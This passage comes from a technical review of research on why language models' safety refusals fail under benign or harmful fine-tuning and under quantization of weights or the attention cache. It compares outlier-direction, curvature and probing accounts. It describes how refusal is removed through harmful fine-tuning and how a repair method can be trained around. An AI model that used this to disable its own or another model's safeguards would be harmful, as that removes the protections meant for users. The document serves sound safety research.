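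Ponkshe and colleagues also found that updates from harmful and mathematical training overlapped more with each other than either did with the original alignment update. If alignment and harmful training mainly acted on the same safety directions, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most.

Their comparison of activations gave a similar result. They took the leading directions for mathematics prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts, and scored the overlap from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (maximum overlap). The directions for harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with those for mathematics than with those for the other harmful set.

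This is good evidence that the leading directions are not specific to safety. It does not rule out a separate refusal direction, because two sets of prompts can share all their leading directions and still differ along a low-variance direction. The overlap formula also does not subtract the average activation, so a coordinate that is large on every prompt would raise the overlap between any two sets.

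Even if refusal lies in outlier directions, damage to them would not explain why refusal fails first if other skills depend on them too. Roh and colleagues found that steering only a model's largest-magnitude dimensions affected refusal at least as much as steering every dimension. But ordinary skills also depend on individual coordinates. When the team zeroed the most damaging single coordinate for each MMLU subject, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 73.3% to 22.0%. Damage to such coordinates would probably harm the whole model, not just refusal.

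### Image inputs that resemble refusal

In models that accept images, the refusal direction can overlap with a large component unrelated to safety. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text prompts in three such models and measured how far activations from safe and unsafe images lay along them. In Gemma 3 4B, activations from both kinds of image had a large component along the refusal direction. Amplifying that component at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of safe inputs.

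To correct the problem, they subtracted the average activation for images of random colours, which have no harmful or harmless content. This removed the component that all images share. The activations for unsafe images then moved towards those for refused text prompts, and the activations for safe images moved towards those for accepted prompts.

The shared component is nearly constant across images, so it adds little to the variance among them, but it still enters the gradient. Fine-tuning on harmless images could therefore change how the model's layers respond to the refusal direction. Fine-tuning these models would be a promising test of the hypothesis, but D'Incà and colleagues did not do it.

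### Detecting harm, deciding to refuse and wording the refusal

A model that refuses a request has to detect that the request is harmful, decide not to help, and produce the words of a refusal. A difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts can come from any of these steps. The studies probably located different steps.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Step most likely located |
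|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts, just before the reply | The decision, since changing the direction changed refusal |
| Jain and colleagues | Safe and unsafe prompts, inside MLP layers | Detection, possibly with the decision |
| Pan and colleagues | Activations before and after safety training, at the first generated token | The decision and perhaps the first words; smaller directions detect signs of jailbreaks |
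| Ponkshe and colleagues | Mathematics and harmful prompts, at the last generated token | Detection at most, mixed with the content of the reply |
| Liu and colleagues | Models trained on different shares of safety data | No single step; repetitive wording may affect the decision |
| Nakamura | Base and chat models, at the last token of the prompt | The decision, since removing the directions reduced refusal |

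A direction that detects danger may not control whether the model refuses. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) studied requests that combine a harmless image and a harmless question into something dangerous. They found directions that detected the danger with scores of up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing these directions either left refusal intact or made the model incoherent.

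An outlier coordinate could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without affecting whether the model refuses. The hypothesis depends most on where the model represents the decision to refuse, because a fine-tuned model may stop refusing while it still detects harm. Researchers could isolate that decision by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with similar ones that it answers.

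The number of directions needed to control a refusal also depends on the reason for the refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), one direction was enough to control refusals on safety grounds, but five were not enough to control refusals in general contexts. This suggests that safety refusals might be fragile simply because one direction largely controls them. A small change to how the model uses that direction could then override refusal, whether or not the activations vary much along it.

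### Safety behaviours other than refusal

None of these studies measures whether honesty, or any other safety behaviour besides refusal, lies in outlier directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* also covers sentiment, which is not a safety behaviour. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed would be a practical place to start ranking kinds of refusal by S and V. The similarities reported so far compare these directions only with one another, not with a model's outlier dimensions.

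## What quantization shows about outliers and refusal

Quantization experiments show that outliers can contribute to a loss of refusal, but in nearly the opposite way from what the hypothesis describes. When a very large channel sets the scale for rounding, the rounding mostly damages the smaller channels around it. A quantized model can therefore lose refusal because refusal lies in those smaller channels rather than in the outliers.

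### How one outlier spoils a shared scale

A quantizer with b bits has 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, with 2ᵇ − 1 steps between them. It often uses one scale for many channels, where a channel is one position in the vector it rounds. The channel with the widest range then sets the step size for all of them.

Suppose one channel runs from −70 to 80, and a second, which the model uses for refusal, runs from −3 to 3. If both are quantized to 4 bits on a shared scale, the range of 150 is divided into 15 steps of 10. Every value in the second channel then rounds to 0, so the difference between 3 and −3 is lost. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of 6/15 = 0.4.

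Rounding changes the outlier's values by at most 5, only about 3% of its range. It changes the refusal channel's values by at most 3, but that is enough to erase all the information the channel carried.

More bits also solve the problem. Covering a range of 150 in steps of 0.4 takes about 375 levels, which requires 9 bits instead of 4. At 8 bits the shared step is about 0.6, which still leaves the refusal channel with 10 steps. This is one reason 8-bit models usually behave much like the originals.

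### Per-channel scales and rotation

One of the two main remedies engineers use is to give every channel its own scale, which leaves the outlier unchanged but stops it from affecting other channels. A version that uses fewer scales gives one to each group of 64 channels, so an outlier affects only the other 63 in its group.

The second remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it, usually with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size. In a vector with 128 channels, rotation spreads a single value of 80 across every channel, adding or subtracting about 7 (80/√128) in each. If the other 127 channels resemble the refusal channel above, each rotated channel has a range roughly 20 to 25 wide, and the rounding steps shrink from 10 to about 1.5.

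Rotation can fix a quantization problem by removing the outlier coordinate, but it keeps the high-variance direction, which is what the hypothesis is about.

### Refusal after compression of the attention cache

The most detailed study of outliers and refusal under quantization is about the attention cache. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to set how much weight their value vectors get. The cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In long conversations it takes up most of the memory, so developers often compress it.

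Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the cached keys and values of eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left the weights alone. They used 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks. Their main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance:

ConditionalFlip = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

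A judge model classified replies as refusals or non-refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The table gives ConditionalFlip on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, when all the channels of a token share a quantization scale.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
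| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |

No single bit width was safe for every model. Model size also mattered. Qwen-2.5-72B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 98.4% of them at 2 bits.

The largest losses happened in models that had broken down generally, so they are weak evidence on whether refusal is more fragile than other abilities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000 at 4 bits, and Gemma's rose from 7.7 to 2,589 at 2 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen also refused 97.2% of safe prompts, up from 4.8%, so it could no longer tell safe prompts from harmful ones.

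Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a silent failure, because at 4 bits it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But the metric behind the 15.2%, ConditionalFlip, counts only refusals that became answers. Mistral refused 63.1% of the 520 requests before compression and 61.9% after, which implies that 50 refusals became answers and about 44 answers became refusals, a net loss of about six. Compression made Mistral's decisions less stable but hardly made the model more compliant overall, and at 3 bits it refused slightly more often than the original.

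Yi-1.5-9B gives better evidence of a selective loss. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31 at 3 bits, but it refused slightly more harmful requests than before. Refusal can evidently fail before or after general ability, depending on the model.

### Per-channel reduction

To find out whether outliers caused the losses, Xu and colleagues first quantized one layer at a time to 3 bits, with a single scale for the whole layer. They called the layer that flipped the most refusals the critical layer. They then repeated the test on that layer with a separate scale for each channel, and measured how much of the damage disappeared:

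PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales) / (flip rate with one shared scale)

PCR stands for per-channel reduction. The results below come from a set of 63 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves.

| Model | Critical layer | Shared scale | Per-channel scales | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 (the first) | 68.8% | 31.2% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | 7.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 100% |

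A PCR above 70% indicates what the paper calls "outlier-crushes-safety", in which refusal depends on ordinary channels and the outliers make the shared quantization steps too coarse for those channels. Separate scales repair this damage. A PCR below 30% indicates "outlier-as-safety", in which refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves and separate scales don't help. The paper also describes a third problem, in which many layers each contribute a little damage, so fixing one layer helps little.

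A short derivation connects PCR to the size of the channels. If a channel spans many steps, its average squared rounding error is the square of the step divided by 12. With one shared scale, the step is R/(2ᵇ − 1), where R is the range of the widest channel. With separate scales, R_c, the range of channel c, takes the place of R. The number of bits cancels when one error is divided by the other, which leaves

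PCR_MSE = 1 − (average of R_c² over the safety channels) / R²

This version of PCR measures the reduction in squared error instead of flips. For the refusal channel in the earlier example, it is 1 − 6²/150² = 99.8%. If that channel had a range of 140, it would be only 13%. If every safety channel has a range of at least (1 − δ)R, then PCR_MSE is at most 2δ − δ². With δ = 0.1, separate scales remove at most 19% of the squared error.

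The formula's error estimate is wrong for channels that fit inside a single step, because a channel that rounds to zero can't lose more than its own signal. The formula also averages over channels. If nine safety channels have a range of 6 and the tenth is an outlier with a range of 150, PCR_MSE is still 90%. An important part of refusal could therefore lie in an outlier even when PCR is high.

### Two incompatible accounts of low PCR

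The paper gives two contradictory explanations of the outlier-as-safety regime. According to its description of the method, safety channels that coincide with outliers are "already well-resolved" under a shared scale, so separate scales bring no improvement. But according to its conclusion, shared scales "crush the very features they must preserve" in the same models.

The arithmetic supports the first account, because the channel with the largest range gets quantization steps that suit its range. But in that case, quantization should do little harm to refusal. A model that lost many refusals and still had a low PCR would need another explanation. For example, the eight levels available at 3 bits may be too few even for a channel with its own scale.

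None of the eleven models clearly fits this regime. The lowest PCR was 50.0%, in Yi-1.5-9B, well above the 30% threshold. Qwen-2.5-7B, at 54.5%, is intermediate, though the paper treats it as outlier-as-safety when discussing rotation. Qwen's category also depends on the prompts. On AdvBench its PCR was 74.2%, which would put it in the opposite regime, while Mistral's fell to between 64% and 70%. Gemma's 100% is based on only three flipped refusals.

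The remedies are a better test because they change the scale of every layer without changing the number of bits. The table compares three ways of rounding the cache to 2 bits, again measured by ConditionalFlip on AdvBench. KIVI is an existing quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale.

| Model | PCR | One scale per token | KIVI | Rotation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
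| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 80.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 17.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 92.4% |

Gemma's recovery is strong evidence that outliers caused its losses. KIVI restored almost every refusal, although it reduced the average squared error in Gemma's cache only from 0.82 to 0.68, probably because the large channels dominate that average. In Mistral, flips dropped by more than 40% even though the average error didn't fall. So the effect on refusal can depend much more on which channels receive the error than on how large the error is.

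PCR itself is a weaker guide. Xu and colleagues report that it predicted the right direction for KIVI in all eight models they tested, but this was easy because KIVI never increased the flip rate. PCR did not predict how much KIVI would help. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and recovery is only about 0.14. DeepSeek-7B, for example, had a PCR of 87.5% and recovered 22.1% of its lost refusals at 2 bits, almost the same as Qwen's 22.5%.

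With rotation, the order of the four models does match their PCR. The paper attributes Qwen's worse result to safety signals in the outlier channels, which rotation dilutes. But at 4 bits, rotation lowered Qwen's flip rate from 90.3% to 78.6%. Dilution alone doesn't explain why rotation would help at 4 bits and harm at 2. Since Qwen had broken down at both widths, a 12-point difference in either direction may be weak evidence about refusal.

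### Which of Qwen's channels matter

One experiment tested the outlier channels directly by rounding some of the channels in Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer to 3 bits and leaving the others at full precision. The outliers here are the 5% of channels with the largest activations, a looser definition than most used for the residual stream.

| Channels rounded | Refusals flipped on AdvBench |
|---|---|
| All, with one shared scale | 82.9% |
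| All, with separate scales | 21.4% |
| Outliers only (top 5%) | 16.1% |
| All except the outliers | 75.1% |
| Smallest half | 0.0% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% |
| Random half | 49.3% |

Most of the damage came from non-outlier channels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Qwen's refusal depends mainly on outliers. The smallest half of the channels made no difference, so the important ones seem to be moderately large channels below the top 5%.

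Rounding the outliers flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped none, so the outliers still matter more than their number suggests. This is the study's most favourable result for the hypothesis, but it could also occur because large channels receive larger errors. In the earlier example, rounding can move the outlier's values by up to 5 and the refusal channel's by only 3, so rounding an outlier could do more damage even if the outlier carries no more information about safety.

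In the other models, the same comparison gives little support to the idea that refusal lies in outliers. Rounding the outliers alone flipped more refusals than rounding everything else in only two of the eleven models, Yi-1.5-9B (six against three) and Qwen-2.5-72B (two against one).

Qwen's critical layer is its first, which raises a further doubt. Keys in that layer are computed before attention has combined any tokens. Each key depends only on a single token and its position, so it can't represent whether the request as a whole is harmful. Rounding errors in these keys more likely disrupt which tokens the model attends to, and refusal fails along with everything else. Two other results fit this explanation. Rounding only the keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only the values flipped 0.6%. Keeping the first two layers at full precision reduced the flip rate from 90.3%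 to 1.9%.

Xu and colleagues also measured the component of the rounding error along the refusal direction, which was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's first layer as in Mistral's critical layer. Most of that gap comes from the total error, which was 4.5 times as large in Qwen. As a share of the total error, the component along the refusal direction was only about 1.8 times as large in Qwen.

### Rounding the weights

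Quantizing the weights is closer to fine-tuning than quantizing the attention cache is, because it changes the model's matrices. Its effect on refusal is less consistent than the results for the cache might suggest. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two settings. In one, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request for the models to continue. In the other, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts with no opening tokens supplied.

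Standard 4-bit quantization had opposite effects on two of the three models. With the supplied opening, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Human labels on a sample showed a rise of 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in that setting, but it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

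Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. If W is a weight matrix and E its rounding error, the 4-bit model uses W + E. The controls included W − E, versions that shuffled the entries of E within small groups, and versions that replaced E with random noise of equal size.

| Average change in harmful replies | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
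|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error seemed to reverse its effect, although neither reversed result was significant on its own. The shifts also grew steadily as Kaya scaled up the real error. Even at half its normal size, it made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, while hardly affecting the model's predictions of ordinary replies. So the pattern of the rounding error determined whether refusal weakened or strengthened. However, the effects of individual shuffled and random errors varied widely, changing Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points.

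These controls are also relevant to the fourth premise. An error spread evenly over a matrix's weights changes the matrix's output mainly through high-variance inputs, as in the earlier two-input example. If disturbing a model through its outliers generally destroyed refusal, random errors should have made both models more compliant. On average they didn't, but larger errors or errors aimed at particular directions might.

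Another quantizer, AWQ, offers a rough test of whether outlier activations are responsible, because it protects the weights that multiply large activations. It removed Llama's shift but left most of Qwen's (+4.8 points). Outlier activations may therefore have contributed to the change in Llama, but they probably don't explain the change in Qwen. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, shifted neither model, even though it used the same number of bits per weight as another version that did shift Qwen.

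Kaya's 8-bit results show how unstable individual refusals are. Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely changed the models' predictions or their overall rates of harmful replies. Yet with the supplied opening, the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. A one-way count such as ConditionalFlip would record about half of these changes as lost refusals. Mistral's results in the cache study look similar, with 50 lost refusals and about 44 changes in the other direction.

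### Does the refusal direction survive?

Quantization, like fine-tuning, could erase refusal or only override it. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), cited by Kaya, found that the refusal direction barely changes under 8-bit quantization or AWQ, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. This is evidence against erasure at those settings, but it doesn't show that a model still uses the direction in the same way, and it doesn't cover the 2-bit and 3-bit caches that caused the largest losses.

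Kaya also measured how far quantization moved the activations along the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit version moved them away from refusal, as expected, and the mirror image moved them slightly towards it. But several versions whose behaviour did not change moved them almost as far. On the jailbreak prompts, the ordinary 4-bit version moved them even further without making Qwen more compliant. A shift along the refusal direction is therefore not enough to predict that refusal will fail.

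A more direct approach would check whether a quantized model still recognises danger, using a measurement that Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Silent Alarm*. Just before the model starts to reply, they find the 100 words at every layer that it is most disposed to use later, and count those related to refusal, risk and illegality. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt that merely sounds alarming, so 0.5 means the model shows no sign of telling them apart. If the score stays high while refusals disappear, the model still recognises the danger but its refusal has been overridden. The same measurement would work on a fine-tuned model.

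### What carries over to fine-tuning

Shared-scale rounding and the outlier hypothesis make opposite predictions about where refusal is safe.

| Where refusal lies | With a coarse shared scale | With fine-tuning, if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| In outlier channels | Mostly survives | Fails first |
| In ordinary channels | Fails first | Mostly survives |

Rounding adds an error whose size doesn't depend on how much a channel varies. If the error has a variance of 1 in every direction, a refusal signal with a variance of 100 remains clear, while a signal with a variance of 1 is only as large as the error. A gradient step, in contrast, tends to be larger along directions where activations are larger.

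Xu and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why refusal is fragile. They define α as the average energy per dimension in the directions that carry refusal, divided by the average over all directions. Refusal is then 1/α times as vulnerable to evenly spread noise as the activations as a whole. Their claim that it is 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable requires α between 0.001 and 0.01. They chose this range to match the gap they saw between refusal and perplexity, rather than measuring α. But if they are right, refusal lies in directions with far less energy than average, which contradicts the third premise.

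Fragility under quantization therefore doesn't imply fragility under fine-tuning. If the cache results carried over directly to the residual stream, Gemma-2-9B's refusal should be among the most resistant to fine-tuning, because it seems to depend on channels outside the outliers. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning several of the eleven models on the same harmless data and comparing each model's drop in refusal with its PCR. But PCR varies so much with the choice of prompts that finding no relationship would mean little.

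The cache results also may not apply to the residual stream, because an outlier channel in the cache is poor evidence of an outlier dimension in the stream. Keys and values are not entries of the stream. Each key channel is a weighted sum of all the stream's normalised coordinates, so it can be large because one coordinate is an outlier, because its weights are large, or because many ordinary coordinates add up. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, the residual stream's outliers are mild by several measures, yet the attention cache had a PCR of 100%. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the model's flip rate on 200 harmful requests from 58% to zero.

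Keys are one possible connection between the two problems. In eight of the nine models Xu and colleagues tested, rounding only the keys to 4 bits caused most or all of the lost refusals, although the losses were tiny in several of these models. Ruscio and Thompson found that fine-tuning updates favour the leading activation directions most in the query and key matrices. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken refusal by changing which tokens the model attends to, even if the refusal direction itself has low variance. Neither study tested this, and fine-tuning updates, unlike rounding error, are trained to change the model's answers.

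## What later fine-tuning does to refusal

The fourth premise is that change along outlier directions erases refusal. Experiments on fine-tuned models mostly suggest that refusal isn't erased. Models that have stopped refusing still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in their activations, and a few safety examples bring the refusals back. These experiments don't show whether changes along outlier directions cause the loss of refusal, and several rival accounts explain the loss without them.

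### Erased or overridden

Fine-tuning erases refusal if it removes the information that refusal depends on, and overrides refusal if that information remains but no longer determines the reply. The refusal rate can fall by the same amount in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which one happened.

One tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a request is harmful. Researchers can fit a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one to check whether the information is still in the same place. They can also refit the probe on the fine-tuned model to check whether the information is there at all. Either probe can succeed even if the model no longer uses the information.

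Activation patching helps to locate where fine-tuning damaged refusal. It copies an activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one while both process the same prompt. If refusal returns, the fine-tuned model's later layers can still turn the original activation into a refusal.

How easily a model relearns refusal is less direct evidence. If it needs far fewer examples than it did the first time, some of the original learning must have survived.

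*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates two further questions: whether similarity to the original refusal direction correlates with harmful compliance, and whether the direction recomputed in the fine-tuned model still controls refusal. The direction could rotate far and still control refusal, so low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that refusal has been erased.

### What survives benign fine-tuning

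Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five benign datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

They fitted probes on the original models and read them at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Separation is the gap between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives the median separation as a share of the separation in the original model. The last row is a control that uses a property unrelated to harm.

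| Measurement | Refusal kept | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token, frozen probe | 101% | 103% |
| Template's last token, frozen probe | 87% | 38% |
| Template's last token, refitted probe | 95% | 67% |
| Template's last token, probe for request length | 72% | 58% |

After fine-tuning, the probes detected no erasure at the request. In every version, the frozen probe had at least a 0.9987 probability of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one (the AUROC), including in a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests.

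Where refusal weakened, the activations at that token shifted by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction stayed the same. Fine-tuning can therefore change activations a lot without changing that separation, so the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it does.

The results at the template's last token were more mixed. Harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. The probe still ranked the two groups almost perfectly, but its original cutoff now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Refitting the probe recovered some of the lost separation, so part of the information had only moved to another direction, but a third of the separation did not come back. The model settles how to begin its reply at this token, so "overridden" describes the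 effect on harm detection better than the effect on the decision to refuse.

Across all 138 versions, those with less remaining separation tended to show a larger rise in harmful answers (rank correlation −0.87). The drift also differed between requests to the same model. On a scale where 0 is the harmless average and 1 is the harmful average, the requests that models answered had a median position of 0.39 at the template token, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95. The position of one answered request, which asked Llama-3.1-8B for tools that collect email addresses from websites, fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template token but rose slightly at the request's last token. A position near zero doesn't guarantee an answer, though, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal.

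The near-perfect scores at the request are also partly due to the harmful and harmless prompts coming from different datasets. On prompts from other sources, versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the original separation at the request and 46% at the template token.

The type of training data also mattered. With LoRA, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all seven models that Cao and colleagues studied most closely, while fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B. A model has the same outlier dimensions whichever dataset is chosen, so their location cannot explain this difference unless training on the two datasets uses those dimensions very differently.

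LoRA weakened refusal in 10 of 15 runs with OLMo-2-13B and in 7 of 15 with Qwen3-14B. This is weak evidence against the earlier suggestion that OLMo-2, whose massive activations are mild, might lose refusal less easily than Qwen. It is weak because the models had different safety training and the mildest activations were measured in smaller versions of OLMo-2.

### What survives harmful fine-tuning

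Harmful fine-tuning should be a harder case, because its data act on refusal directly. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six chat models on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models refused at least 91% of harmful test prompts before training and at most 6% after 100 examples.

Frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with AUROCs from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier using only the words in the prompts scored about 0.84, and the probes scored higher in 67 of 72 cases. But the scores of all prompts often shifted together, so the original cutoff classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 cases.

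The separation that survives fine-tuning comes mostly from pretraining. Three base models with no safety training separated the same prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their chat versions. A chat model would therefore probably still pass the probe test even if fine-tuning had erased everything that safety training added. The same doubt applies to Cao and colleagues' results at the request's last token. Probes show that models still detect harm, but not whether they retain anything they learned about refusing.

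### Where refusal loses out

Guo and colleagues looked for the layers at which compliance overtakes refusal. They compared a model with extra safety training, which gave no unsafe answers on their test, with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. To see which reply each layer favoured, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activation to score every possible next token. They then subtracted the highest compliance-token score from the highest refusal-token score.

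In the original model, this margin became positive near the output, so the model refused. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin never became positive.

Guo and colleagues then patched the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position that produces the first token of the reply. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and they conclude that this layer is the main cause of the change. But the figure would be close to 100% almost wherever the change arose, because only a normalisation and one matrix come after the final layer, so a patch there replaces nearly everything the fine-tuned model has computed.

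The change appears earlier in other measurements. In five of Cao and colleagues' eight models, the loss at the template token was visible by halfway through the layers. Lee and colleagues also patched one layer at a time, but at every token of the prompt and the reply. Refusal returned abruptly at a middle layer, around 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers could still produce a refusal when they received the original activations, even though fine-tuning had changed their weights too.

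The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. Patching a single token leaves the other tokens' activations as fine-tuning made them, and later attention layers can carry their effects back to the patched token. The training also differed, since Guo and colleagues studied benign training of all the weights and Lee and colleagues studied harmful training with LoRA.

The location of the damage also depends on which layers are trained. When Lee and colleagues kept the first 18 layers of Llama unchanged and trained it again on 100 harmful examples, refusal still disappeared, but the layer at which patching restored it moved later, to layer 27 or 28. Outlier dimensions can persist through most of a model's layers, so the hypothesis could still be true. But a map of the original model's outliers would need to predict both locations, given which layers a developer allows to change.

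### Removing the strongest part of an update

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the weights directly. A singular value decomposition writes an update as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to the input along vᵢ and changes the output along uᵢ. Its energy is σᵢ², and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

In four models, removing the two strongest directions from each updated matrix restored refusal to 76–100% wherever the harmful training had worked. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%. But removing random directions takes out much less energy, so this comparison doesn't show that the two strongest directions have a special role in refusal.

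The repair recovered 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's original refusal rate after short training runs that changed only the attention matrices, but only 74% when LoRA also adapted the MLP matrices and 35% when training lasted eight passes through the data instead of three. Someone who knows about the repair can also train a model in a way that defeats it. The damage from short training therefore lies mostly in a few strong parts of the update, but this is not true of lost refusal in general.

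A few dominant directions of the update account for the damage, but these need not be dominant directions of the activations, so the result doesn't necessarily support the outlier hypothesis. For example, suppose an update has singular values σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1, with input directions v₁ and v₂. The activations along v₁ and v₂ are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, respectively.

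| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of update energy | 90% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of the output change | 3 | 10 |
| Share of the output change's variance | 8% | 92% |

Removing the first part of the update eliminates 90% of its energy but only 8% of the variation it causes. If refusal still came back, the update must have done the damage through the low-variance direction.

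This kind of mismatch can arise because even a direction with very large activations gets little gradient when the contributions of different tokens cancel. To connect the repair with outliers, a researcher would have to measure how much the model's activations vary along v₁ and v₂ on harmful prompts.

A simple shift along the refusal direction also doesn't fully explain the lost refusal. When Lee and colleagues restored the original model's component along that direction in the damaged layers of Llama, they recovered little refusal. Copying the whole activation recovered much more.

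### How easily refusal comes back

After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples had broken refusal, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, they needed 50. Scores on three general tests mostly held up, so the model had not broken down broadly, but those tests would not show whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Starting the reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" also restored some refusals without any training. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This fits the idea that refusal fails at the beginning of the reply. It is weaker evidence that learned refusal survives, because a model with no safety training might also decline after an apology.

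Recovery can only be called quick by comparison with first-time learning, and Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) make that comparison in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it with other data and then trained them towards it again. The models learned faster the second time in experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. This is good evidence that some effect of the first training remains after the reversal, even when the visible behaviour has weakened.

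An earlier result supports this. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed safety directions in the most relevant attention heads of original chat models and added them to the same heads in fine-tuned versions. Harmful answers from models trained on toxic data fell from 60% to below 1%, while the share of ordinary requests that the models answered fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. The fine-tuned layers evidently still responded to the original directions, but this doesn't show that the models would produce enough of that signal on their own.

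These recoveries, together with the patching results, make it unlikely that fine-tuning completely erased refusal in the cases studied. Updates along outlier directions could still override refusal, but other explanations locate the weakness elsewhere.

### Sharp curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain fragility through the curvature of the loss in weight space. If a model's weights are already the best possible for refusal, any small change Δθ makes refusal worse by about

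½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. If F has a few very large eigenvalues, a small weight change along their eigenvectors does great harm, while one along most other directions does almost none.

Ordinary fine-tuning might be expected to miss these few sharp directions. Springer and colleagues argue that it bends towards them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let H describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

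−tg + ½t²Hg

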